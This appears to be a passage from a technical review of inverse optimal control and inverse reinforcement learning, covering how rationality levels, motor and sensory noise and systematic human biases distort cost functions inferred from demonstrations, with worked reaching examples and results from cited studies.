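Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier studies often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or give it a fixed value by rule of thumb. The reaching example shows what this can do. Suppose the stops again have mean 1 and variance 0.5, but all the variance now comes from random choice. An observer fixes the accuracy weight and β at 1 and fits only θ. The likelihood is highest when the expected value of y² equals the observed average, 1.5:

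4/(1 + θ)² + 1/(2(1 + θ)) = 1.5.

The solution is θ ≈ 0.81. With β fixed, the model can produce more scatter only by lowering θ, which flattens the cost. The fit is a compromise in which the predicted mean stop (1.11) and the predicted variance (0.28) are both wrong, and more recordings don't correct them.

If β is also free, the model can match both the mean and the variance. A mean of 1 gives θ = 1, and a variance of 0.5 then gives β = 0.5.

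Fitting β in this way keeps the problem convex. The exponent −β(θy² + (y − a)²) equals −(w₁y² + w₂(y − a)²), with w₁ = βθ and w₂ = β, and the negative log-likelihood is convex in w₁ and w₂. The best fit is w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, which gives β = w₂ = 0.5 and θ = w₁/w₂ = 1.

Behaviour determines only the product of β and the weights, so the value of β depends on the rule used to scale the weights. If the weights must sum to one, the same stops give weights of (0.5, 0.5) and β = 1. Values of β from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies use the same cost terms, units and scaling rule.

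Even with a scale rule, estimating β requires repeated movements. With only one reach, the fit matches it exactly and the estimate of β then grows without limit. In the example, the estimate from 25 reaches is typically off by about 30%.

Anything the model leaves out also affects the estimate. With the earlier mixture of sensor, motor and choice errors, the fit would still give β = 0.5, although the true value was 1. A missing cost term can also lower the estimate, as it did for the robot arm of Lourenço and colleagues.

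### Guessing β too high or too low

Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong β in simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. They gave a simulated person four known rewards and asked for five pieces of feedback on each. They then took the β that made this feedback most probable and used it to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, this calibrated β led to much better rewards than the default of β = 1 and did about as well as the true β.

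Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and the same is true in the reaching example. If the observer assumes β = 1 but the true value is 0.1, the estimate of θ tends to 0.14 and the predicted stop to 1.75. If the true value is 10, the estimate of θ tends to 1.23 and the predicted stop to 0.90, which is much closer to the correct stop at 1.

A high β makes the model assign low probability to mistakes. Suppose a person chooses from a finite set of movements and picks one that costs 0.5 more than the best. Under the true cost function, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−0.5β), which is 0.61 for β = 1 but 0.007 for β = 10. With β = 10, the fit will therefore favour some other cost function that makes the mistake look deliberate.

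Ghosal and colleagues therefore sensibly recommend erring towards a low β, but they overstate one of their supporting arguments. They state that if the person is perfectly optimal, the true reward maximises the likelihood for any assumed β. Their proof leaves out the partition function, and the reaching example contradicts the claim, because a fit with β = 1 gives θ = 1.27 when every stop is exactly at 1. Underestimating β is a smaller mistake here than overestimating it, but it still biases the inferred cost.

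The value of β also affects whether a robot should ask for demonstrations or comparisons, in which it shows a person two movements and asks which is better. In the grid worlds, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high, and less informative when it was low. A very noisy person's demonstration may reveal little about the reward, whereas in a comparison the robot can choose two movements that differ in a useful way. A robot with the wrong β may therefore collect the wrong kind of data as well as misinterpret it.

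A small study with seven people gave similar results. Each person provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, using controls designed to make demonstrating difficult. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Calibration improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose what to ask.

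Calibration requires a task in which the engineer knows the person's cost. An engineer can easily tell someone that red squares are worth three points, but would find it much harder to tell them how much to mind effort in their shoulder. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The β from a calibration task may also be wrong for the real task if the two differ in difficulty.

### When β varies with the state

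People are more reliable in some situations than in others. A driver may hold a lane almost perfectly but park badly. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state, so that the probability of a movement is proportional to

exp(−Σ β(x) × c(x)),

where the sum runs over the states x in the movement and c(x) is the cost of each. Both β(x) and c(x) are weighted sums of the same features.

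Only the product of β and the cost function affects the probabilities. Swapping their weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so we can't tell from recordings of one person which weights belong to which function. Lerner proposes recording several people who share a cost function but differ in β. Assuming a shared cost is reasonable when everyone has the same clear instructions, but less so for preferences such as how closely to pass a laptop.

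Another drawback of the formula is that it treats places where people are clumsy as places they like to be. Suppose two routes both cost 2, and β is 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The exponents are −2 and −0.2, so the model predicts that the person takes the second route 86% of the time. The model would avoid this if β(x) governed only the choice of action in state x, with that choice based on the ordinary expected remaining cost.

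The evidence so far is slight. Lerner recovered the weights from simulated movements in one small grid world but did not compile systematic results. The planned experiments, including one on existing recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game, did not take place.

### Motor noise that grows with the command

Models of human motor control explain variability in more physical terms. A well-established finding is that motor noise grows in proportion to the command, so stronger pushes are less precise. This dependence changes the best plan as well as the scatter of movements around it.

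Suppose the motor error in the reaching example has a standard deviation of κy₀, where y₀ is the intended stop. The expected cost is then

θ(1 + κ²)y₀² + (y₀ − a)² + κ²y₀²,

and the best aim is

y₀ = a/((1 + θ)(1 + κ²)).

With θ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the person aims for 0.8 instead of 1, because a shorter reach also reduces the scatter. An observer who assumes that the noise has a constant size infers θ = 1.5 from the average stopping point and mistakes caution for laziness. With κ = 0.1, the estimate is 1.02, so the effect is small when the noise is small.

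Reaches to a second target show whether the noise grows with the distance reached. Moving the target from 2 to 4 raises the standard deviation of the stopping points from 0.4 to 0.8, whereas constant motor noise and the Boltzmann model both predict no change. Dividing the standard deviation by the average stopping point gives κ = 0.5, which can then be used to recover the correct θ.

### People who cannot sense their own state exactly

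Sensory noise adds another layer. A person doesn't know exactly where their hand is, so they act on an estimate. The standard model of this has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost:

next state = Ax + Bu + constant noise + noise proportional to u,

sensed signal = Hx + constant noise + noise proportional to x.

H determines which parts of the state the person can sense. A filter combines each new signal with a prediction to update the person's estimate of the state, and a controller turns that estimate into an action. The same equations can handle a sensory delay if the state also includes its values from recent time steps. With 10 ms steps and a 100 ms delay, a state of four numbers grows to as many as 44.

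If all the noise has constant size, the best controller is the same as it would be with no noise. Proportional noise changes the best controller and makes the controller and filter depend on each other. A standard method from 2005 by Emanuel Todorov finds both approximately by improving them in turn.

The observer's problem is harder still, because the recording shows the person's movement but not what they sensed, believed or commanded. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, solve it by keeping track of a probability distribution over the person's estimate. For each candidate set of weights, their method works as follows:

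1. Find the controller and filter with Todorov's method.
2. Starting from a Gaussian distribution over the person's estimate, predict the joint distribution of the next true state and the next estimate.
3. Replace this distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, since proportional noise makes the exact distribution non-Gaussian.
4. Compute the probability of the recorded next state.
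5. Use the recorded state to update the distribution over the person's estimate, and return to step 2.

Multiplying the probabilities from step 4 gives the approximate likelihood. If the camera is noisy or records only positions, its error is a separate term from the person's motor and sensory noise.

In a simulated one-joint reach, Schultheis and colleagues took the noise levels as known and inferred three cost weights from 100 movements. The error in the logarithms of the weights was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when they left out proportional noise, and to 0.702 when they replaced it with constant noise of the same average size. If the logarithms are natural, these errors correspond to about 3%, a factor of six and a factor of two, respectively. The same model generated and fitted the data, so the comparison shows how much proportional noise can matter when it is present, but not how well the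 model describes people.

The only real recordings in the study came from a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the inferred weights looked like the monkey's, but nobody knows its true weights.

Finding the controller and filter for one set of weights took about a second on an ordinary computer. Schultheis and colleagues used a derivative-free search, and trying 500 sets this way would take around eight minutes.

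### Inferring the noise and the cost together

The noise levels may be unknown too. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, infer them from the mean and covariance of repeated movements. Their bilevel method alternates between grid searches over cost weights and over noise levels. Each grid covers only a few unknowns at a time to limit the number of forward solves.

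They simulated a hand moving in a plane for about 0.4 seconds, with eight cost weights. With constant noise and 14 noise levels, the search took 247 seconds on eight processor cores. With proportional noise and 16 noise levels, it took 19.9 hours, nearly 300 times as long, partly because every forward solve became iterative and partly because the search needed a finer grid.

The fitted movements matched the true ones almost perfectly in both cases, but many of the parameters were wrong. With proportional noise, the method recovered the size of the command-dependent motor noise to within 3%, but one sensory noise level came out nearly 700 times too large and one cost weight almost five times too large. Karg and colleagues attribute the sensory errors to the filter, which compensates for noisy signals and so hides the noise from anyone who sees only the movement. More repetitions wouldn't have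 helped, because the method already had the exact means and covariances. An experimenter would have to vary the sensing, for example by dimming the lights, or measure sensory noise in a separate task.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, extend the likelihood approach to bodies with nonlinear dynamics. They linearise these dynamics around the recorded movement, which avoids solving the forward problem repeatedly for each candidate. One backward pass then gives an approximate controller, and one forward pass gives the filter and the likelihood. This also makes gradients easy to compute.

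Their formula keeps the person's three sources of randomness apart. At each step, the predicted covariance is

J_b Σ_b J_bᵀ + J_v J_vᵀ + J_w J_wᵀ + J_ξ J_ξᵀ.

The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the person's estimate, and the others come from motor noise, sensory noise and random choice. Each matrix J describes how one source affects the next state and estimate.

They compared this method with a maximum-entropy method that has no model of sensing. Each of the four simulated tasks had 100 sets of true values for two cost weights, the motor noise and the sensory noise, with 50 movements per set. The table gives the median relative error over all four unknowns and the average time for one fit on a single processor core.

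| Task | Error with sensing modelled | Error without | Time with sensing modelled (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 | 140 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 | 64 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 | 31 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 | 115 |

Part of the gap comes from the noise levels, which the simpler method was not designed to infer. The four unknowns did not include β, so the tests don't show whether the method can distinguish random choice from motor noise in practice.

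A further simulation shows how ignoring perception can distort the inferred cost itself. A person crosses a dark room where they can judge their position well only near a lamp. They walk to the lamp first to work out where they are, then go to the target. The method that does not model sensing inferred that the person liked being on the lamp's side of the room. The method of Straub and colleagues correctly inferred that the person saw poorly in the dark and had almost no liking for the lamp. A robot that used the first result would keep steering people towards the lamp even with all the lights on.

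The linearisation fails when a person's beliefs are far from Gaussian, for example when they think a cup is in one of two cupboards. Straub and colleagues also doubt that the method scales to many unknowns, because of local minima and ambiguity.

### The price of a richer noise model

The table compares the additions with a maximum-likelihood fit that has a fixed β and a cost linear in its weights.

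| Addition | Extra unknowns | Extra computation for each candidate | Still convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One β for everyone | 1 | None | Yes, after the substitution |
| β from a calibration task | 1, fitted beforehand | None, but the calibration needs its own forward solves | Yes |
| A shared cost with a β for each person | 1 per person | A separate Z for each person | No |
| β that depends on the state | 1 per feature and person | A separate Z for each person | No |
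| Known sensor noise | None | An average over possible true movements | Not in general |
| Proportional motor and sensory noise | None if known, 16 in Karg and colleagues' test | An iterative solve for the controller and filter | No |
| The same for nonlinear bodies | 2 in Straub and colleagues' tests | One backward and one forward pass | No |

Fitting a single β takes little enough computation to do by default whenever there are repeated movements. Measuring the sensor noise separately is also worthwhile, since it adds no unknowns. The full sensorimotor models make most sense when the person can't see well, moves fast enough for proportional noise to matter, or is the subject of the study.

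## Learning from demonstrators who make systematic errors

Random errors average out over many demonstrations, but consistent ones do not. Suppose the person in the reaching example has a true effort weight of θ = 1, so their best stopping point is 1. If they always undershoot, stopping at 0.8 on average, then matching that average gives θ = 2/0.8 − 1 = 1.5. The fit looks perfect, because a person with θ = 1.5 who made no mistakes would also stop at 0.8.

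More data only makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. If the stops scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of θ falls from about 0.3 after 25 reaches to 0.016 after 10,000, but the estimate stays near 1.5.

Recording other targets exposes some errors but not others. A person who always stops 0.2 short would stop at 1.8 for a target at 4. That gives θ = 1.22, and the observer would notice that this differs from 1.5. A person who always covers 80% of the best distance would stop at 1.6, which gives 1.5 again. The examples below use this proportional undershoot.

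How much harm the error does depends on how the inferred cost function is used. If a robot reached to 0.8 on the person's behalf, the true cost would be 2.08, only 4% above the minimum of 2. But the inferred weight on effort is 50% too high, which would mislead anyone trying to learn how much the person minds effort.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two unknowns, the person's reward function and their planner. The planner is whatever process turns the reward into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. If the planner is unconstrained, any reward can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

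In the reaching example, all of these people stop at 0.4a for a target at a:

| Cost | Planner |
|---|---|
| θ = 1 | Covers 80% of the best distance |
| θ = 1.5 | Stops at the best point |
| θ = 0 | Covers 40% of the best distance |
| Any θ | Always goes 40% of the way to the target |
| θ = 1.5 with the sign of the cost reversed | Picks the highest-cost stop |

Moving the target or the wall can resolve some of the ambiguities in earlier sections, but this one can remain after any number of experiments, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

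A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few lines of code can turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards combined with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that looks one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for exactly the actions that the person takes.
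3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The other steps assume a programming language whose basic operations are short, which is true of ordinary languages but not of every possible one.

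### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two sets of such assumptions. Both sets assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the person is close to optimal, and the other that the observer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks.

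Assuming that the person is near-optimal rules out the reversed cost in the table. It also rules out the explanation that the person wants to reach the target but covers only 40% of the distance. But it favours θ = 1.5 with perfect planning over the true explanation, so moderate errors remain.

We can correct for the undershoot by measuring it in a task whose goal we know. Suppose a game pays only for accuracy, so the best stop is 2, and the person stops at 1.6. That is 80% of the best distance, so we divide their usual stop of 0.8 by 80% to get an intended stop of 1, which gives the correct θ of 1. This works only if the payment made the person stop caring about effort, because a perfect planner who still gave effort a weight of 0.25 during the game would also stop at 1.6.

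Asking people which of two stopping points they prefer can also help. Someone with θ = 1 prefers a stop at 1 to a stop at 0.8, since the costs are 2 and 2.08. Someone with θ = 1.5 prefers 0.8, since the costs are 2.5 and 2.4. One question would therefore distinguish between these two values of θ, provided the person answers it without the misjudgement that shortened their reach. An answer is also behaviour, so the impossibility argument still applies to it, but trusting a simple comparison is a weaker assumption than trusting every movement.

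Shah and colleagues tested what happens without such an assumption by training a neural network to imitate a simulated demonstrator's planner while inferring the rewards. With an optimal demonstrator, a network that started from near-optimal planning predicted 63.6% of the demonstrator's actions in new mazes, and planning with the inferred rewards achieved 88.5% of the best possible return. A network that started from scratch predicted more of the actions, 72.4%, but learned almost nothing useful about the goal, as planning with its inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of the best possible return.

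### How much a small modelling error matters

No model of a person is exact, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model can give a badly wrong cost. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small Kullback-Leibler divergence, but whose inferred weights have a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

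This construction changes the person's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, by a factor of a billion in one illustration. The intervals are so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes, but maximum likelihood uses only the probability density at the recorded actions. A real person's bias would not be concentrated on the exact actions that happened to be recorded.

Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for better-behaved cases. Suppose the log-probability of every action, as a function of the weights, curves downwards at a rate of at least c, for both the person and the model. Then

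expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model.

Suppose β = 1 and the undershooting person's behaviour has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the model predicts a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation. The divergence is then 0.08. For θ between 0 and 2, c is about 0.245, so the error in θ is at most 0.81. A maximum-likelihood fit with β fixed at 1 gives θ = 1.42, an error of 0.42. This estimate differs from 1.5 because the fit uses the scatter as well as the mean. The bound holds, but it is about twice the actual error.

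The bound also tightens slowly. It limits the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29%. If two different sets of weights predict the same behaviour, no positive c exists and the bound does not limit the error. The bound is therefore most useful for short lists of cost terms that have passed the rank test, and of little use for a neural network.

The experiments used simulated people in three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The only unknown was the reward at the goal in the grid worlds and the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander. The simulated people were short-sighted, misunderstood the effects of their actions or had not finished learning the task. In all these cases, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

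Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. Many did not compensate properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all 10, then mixed it with a near-optimal policy in different proportions to get models of varying accuracy. The better the model matched the players, the smaller the error in the inferred cost. This is encouraging, but the cost had only one unknown, which left little room for different costs to explain the same behaviour.

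### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified exactly which modelling errors are harmless. They count an inferred reward as good enough if, for instance, it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Two rewards give the same ranking only if they differ by no more than positive scaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value. A modelling error is harmless when the person behaves exactly as the model would under some reward equivalent to the true one.

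A wrong β passes this test because it only rescales the cost. In the previous section, a wrong β biased θ only because the observer had fixed the accuracy weight at 1.

A person with effort weight θ who covers 80% of the best distance behaves like a perfect planner with effort weight 1.25θ + 0.25. The undershoot fails the test because this change in weight alters which stopping points are better than others, which rescaling the cost would not do.

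Most errors in the behavioural model make the inferred reward at least slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate remove the differences between two rewards that don't affect how they rank policies, then measure the remaining distance on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the opposite ranking). They conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model, including errors in parameters such as the discount rate, can produce very large errors in the reward.

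They also criticise the earlier bound for assuming that a unique reward fits best, for using a curvature condition that is hard to interpret, and for measuring harm by the ordinary distance between weights. That distance is a poor measure because two rewards can be far apart yet differ only in scale, or very close together yet rank policies in opposite orders.

The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward in a class that can be very broad, while Hong and colleagues assume there is no ambiguity and bound the average error. An engineer with three well-separated cost terms can reasonably expect a small bias to do limited damage, but that expectation is unjustified if the cost function is flexible or the robot must act in situations far from those demonstrated.

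### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A demonstrator who makes systematic errors can sometimes reveal more than a perfect planner. In the example with a wall at 0.8, every perfect planner with θ up to 1.5 stops at the wall. Someone who covers 80% of the best unobstructed distance stops at the wall only if θ is at most 1. If their θ is 1.2, they stop at 0.73, and an observer who knows about the undershoot can recover θ.

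To study how systematic errors affect cost inference, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) changes individual parts of the Bellman equation. Shortening the horizon or discounting the future more heavily makes a simulated person short-sighted. Raising each outcome's probability to a power, then rescaling, makes them overestimate or underestimate their control over events. Other changes make them optimistic, averse to losses, or concerned only with the best moment of an experience.

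One study generated 20 random tasks with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, and inferred the rewards by exact Bayesian calculation from up to 30 steps of behaviour. When the observer knew the demonstrator's bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between others under one of four possible rewards. Identifying the reward with certainty would give 1.386 units of information. Chan and colleagues also fitted the reward using Levine and Koltun's local approximation. In the table, a cosine similarity of 1 means the recovered weights are in the right proportions.

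| Driver's planning horizon (steps) | Information gained | Cosine similarity to true weights | Return from planning with the recovered reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The far-sighted driver merged similarly under all four rewards, but a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed that preference.

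The observer needs to know about the bias. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be less accurate than its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off, and the observer concludes that the small reward is nearly as good.

The model of the bias does not have to be exact. In many of the tests, using the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than the Boltzmann model. In the reaching example, where the person covers 80% of the best distance, an observer who assumes 70% or 90% infers θ = 0.75 or 1.25, both closer to the true value of 1 than the uncorrected 1.5. Assuming 60% gives 0.5, which is no better than ignoring the undershoot.

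Chan and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators in this study. They explain that experimenters cannot choose a real person's biases or independently access that person's true reward.

### What the remedies require

Each remedy replaces the assumption of near-optimal behaviour with a different one.

| Remedy | What has to be true | Forward solves while learning the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build a known bias into the planner | The engineer knows the type of bias and its approximate strength | At least one, with the bias, for each candidate cost |
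| Learn the bias | It is the same across tasks, and the person is near-optimal or some goals are known | No exact ones, but many runs of an approximate planner |
| Rank the demonstrations | Someone can tell better movements from worse | None |
| Create rankings by adding noise | More noise makes the movement worse | None, but the robot has to run noisy copies |
| Weight demonstrators by confidence | Some of them are unbiased, and the weights favour them | As many as the underlying method needs |
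| Include failures | The labels are right | As many as the underlying method needs |
| Intersect the feasible costs | Someone can limit how far each person falls short | None separately, but one large linear programme |

The most direct approach is to build a known bias into the forward solver, so that it plans as the person does, and leave the outer search unchanged. This can be quicker than assuming rationality, since a short-sighted planner looks only a few steps ahead. The danger is choosing the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who models the student as overvaluing immediate rewards may decide that the student enjoys writing late at night.

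### Learning the bias from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues' planner was a value iteration network, a neural network that approximates value iteration. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can first adjust it to match how the person plans and then, with the network held fixed, adjust the rewards to match what the person does.

They tested this on random 14 by 14 grids with twelve simulated demonstrators. Six were free of noise: an optimal one, two that discounted the future inconsistently, a short-sighted one, and two that misjudged probabilities. The other six were noisy versions of these. The known-goal method had 7,000 grids with known rewards and inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. The table gives each group's average return from planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible return.

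| Assumption about the demonstrator | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned from known goals | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Soft value iteration, computed exactly | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the demonstrator's bias is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. Averaged across demonstrators, however, the learned planners did better, because the exact planner failed badly on several of the noisy ones.

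For noise-free demonstrators, learning the bias was no better than assuming optimality with the same network. But it worked for both noise-free and noisy demonstrators, so nobody had to decide in advance whether a demonstrator was noisy. The gains were largest for noisy demonstrators with inconsistent discounting, where learning the bias with known goals raised the return from about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption to nearly 99%.

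The data requirement is the main obstacle for robotics. No person will demonstrate 7,000 tasks with known goals, and in this test each demonstration specified the action for every square of the grid. People may also have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### Ranking demonstrations

T-REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2019, learns from demonstrations that someone has ordered from worst to best. It fits a cost under which better demonstrations cost less, using the probability

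P(s₁ is better than s₂) = exp(−C(s₁)) / (exp(−C(s₁)) + exp(−C(s₂))).

Learning a cost function from comparisons between pairs of recorded movements requires no forward solve during training. With demonstrations, the partition function covers every movement the demonstrator could have made. A judge comparing two movements has only two options, so the sum in the denominator needs only two terms. Each training step therefore evaluates the cost along just two recordings, and the robot solves the forward problem only after training, when it plans with the learned cost.

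Rankings can correct the undershoot. Suppose the person's stops include 1.1, 0.8 and 1.3, and a judge ranks them in that order from best to worst. Preferring 1.1 to 0.8 implies θ < 1.11, and preferring 0.8 to 1.3 implies θ > 0.90, so the ranking is consistent with the true value of 1 and rules out 1.5.

However, the ranked movements must cover the right range. If the stops are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, ranked from best to worst, any θ from 0 to 1.86 fits the ranking. A robot that used θ = 0 would reach to 2, at a true cost of 4, nearly twice that of the best demonstration.

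D-REX, published by Brown and colleagues in 2020, removes the need for a judge. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, runs the copy with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This cannot correct the undershoot if the noise is symmetric. The robot has to learn from how the noise changes the movement, and symmetric noise only spreads the stops evenly around the person's mistake, at about 0.8. With both weights free, the cost that best explains the ranking is therefore symmetric about 0.8, which means θ = 1.5.

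*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out two further limits of ranking methods. The existing theory gives conditions for outperforming the demonstrator but not for recovering the true set of rewards. Demonstrators also cannot be ranked when they are equally good overall but skilled at different parts of the task.

### Confidence weights and failures

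When demonstrators differ in quality, a method can give the better ones more weight. If one person stops at 1 on average and another at 0.8, equal weights give θ = 1.22, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.04. If everyone undershoots by the same proportion, changing the weights does not reduce the error.

Consistency is a poor basis for weighting demonstrators. Suppose the accurate person's stops have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the undershooter's have a standard deviation of 0.1. Weighting each person by the inverse of their variance gives the undershooter 25 times the accurate person's weight and produces an estimate of θ = 1.48.

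A demonstrator's expertise can also vary within a task. Lerner describes a 2022 method that learns representations of demonstrators and states, and estimates a person's expertise in a state from the similarity between their representation and the state's. Its policies earned higher rewards than those of leading imitation methods in grid worlds, robot manipulation and chess endgames, but the method does not learn a cost function.

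Failed demonstrations are also informative, because a failure should have a higher cost than a success. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues uses failures to reduce ambiguity. If the person's stop at 0.8 counts as a success, a failure at 0.3 implies θ < 2.64 and one at 1.6 implies θ > 0.67. That range still includes both 1 and 1.5, so failures this far from the best stop would not reveal the undershoot.

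### Costs that fit several imperfect people

Kim and colleagues drop the Boltzmann model and require only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Each limit defines the set of feasible rewards, under which that demonstrator's shortfall is at most ε. If the limits are correct, the true reward must lie in every demonstrator's set, so the method takes the intersection of the sets.

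In the reaching example, with the accuracy weight fixed at 1, the shortfall of a stop at y for the target at 2 is

(1 + θ) × (y − 2/(1 + θ))².

The undershooting person's shortfall at θ = 1 is 0.08. If the observer knows the shortfall is at most 0.08, the stop at 0.8 allows any θ from 1 to 2.13. Suppose a second person with the same cost overshoots and stops at 1.1, with a shortfall of 0.02. If the observer knows that limit too, the second stop allows θ from 0.65 to 1. Only θ = 1 is in both ranges, although neither person stopped in the right place. Inferring θ from the average of their stops would give 1.11. With a looser limit of 0.1 for both people, the ranges overlap from 0.95 to 1.25.

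For a finite task, the method adds the shortfall limits to the Bellman inequalities in a linear programme. This programme is again too large for a seven-joint arm on a fine grid. A neural-network version replaces the constraints with penalties.

Adding a person can never enlarge the intersection. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the new person's limit is less than the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators did not cover, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 500 pairs and the new one spends half their time on other pairs, the intersection shrinks if their limit is below 0.001. Kim and colleagues also prove that the method can recover the right rewards without any near-optimal demonstrator, provided that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit.

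They tested this in a simulated 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and each knew a different one. Each demonstrator provided 100 recordings of 40 steps, and every limit was 0.1. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps, with zero being a perfect result.

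| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to the best route. Maximum entropy favoured the most common behaviour in the demonstrations, and most demonstrators ignored most portals.

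However, a reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect zero on this measure while giving no information about the goal. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward from the feasible set that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. This adds the assumption that the baseline really is worse.

The limits are the hardest part to supply. If the observer sets the undershooter's limit at 0.05 instead of 0.08, the smallest feasible θ is 1.10, which excludes the true value. The observer can detect this mistake if the second person's limit is still 0.02, because no θ then satisfies both limits, but could not detect it from the undershooter alone. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data, but that requires a way to recognise good performance without knowing the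 true cost.

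## Checking the inferred cost before a robot uses it

An inverse method returns a cost function even when its assumptions are wrong. Four checks catch many of the resulting errors: recovering known weights from simulated data, predicting movements not used in the fit, testing the cost in a changed situation, and comparing different costs that fit equally well. This order makes sense because a method that fails on simulated data is not worth testing on people.

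### Recovering known weights from simulated movements

Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so testing starts with a simulated person. The engineer picks weights, solves the forward problem to produce a movement, adds noise to it, runs the inverse method on the noisy movement and compares the recovered weights with the originals.

The simulated data must include realistic noise, because some methods fail only on noisy data. The residual method, for example, recovers θ = 1 exactly from noise-free stops but not from noisy ones. The simulation should also match the sampling rate, filtering and number of repeats of the real recordings, since these strongly affect terms such as jerk.

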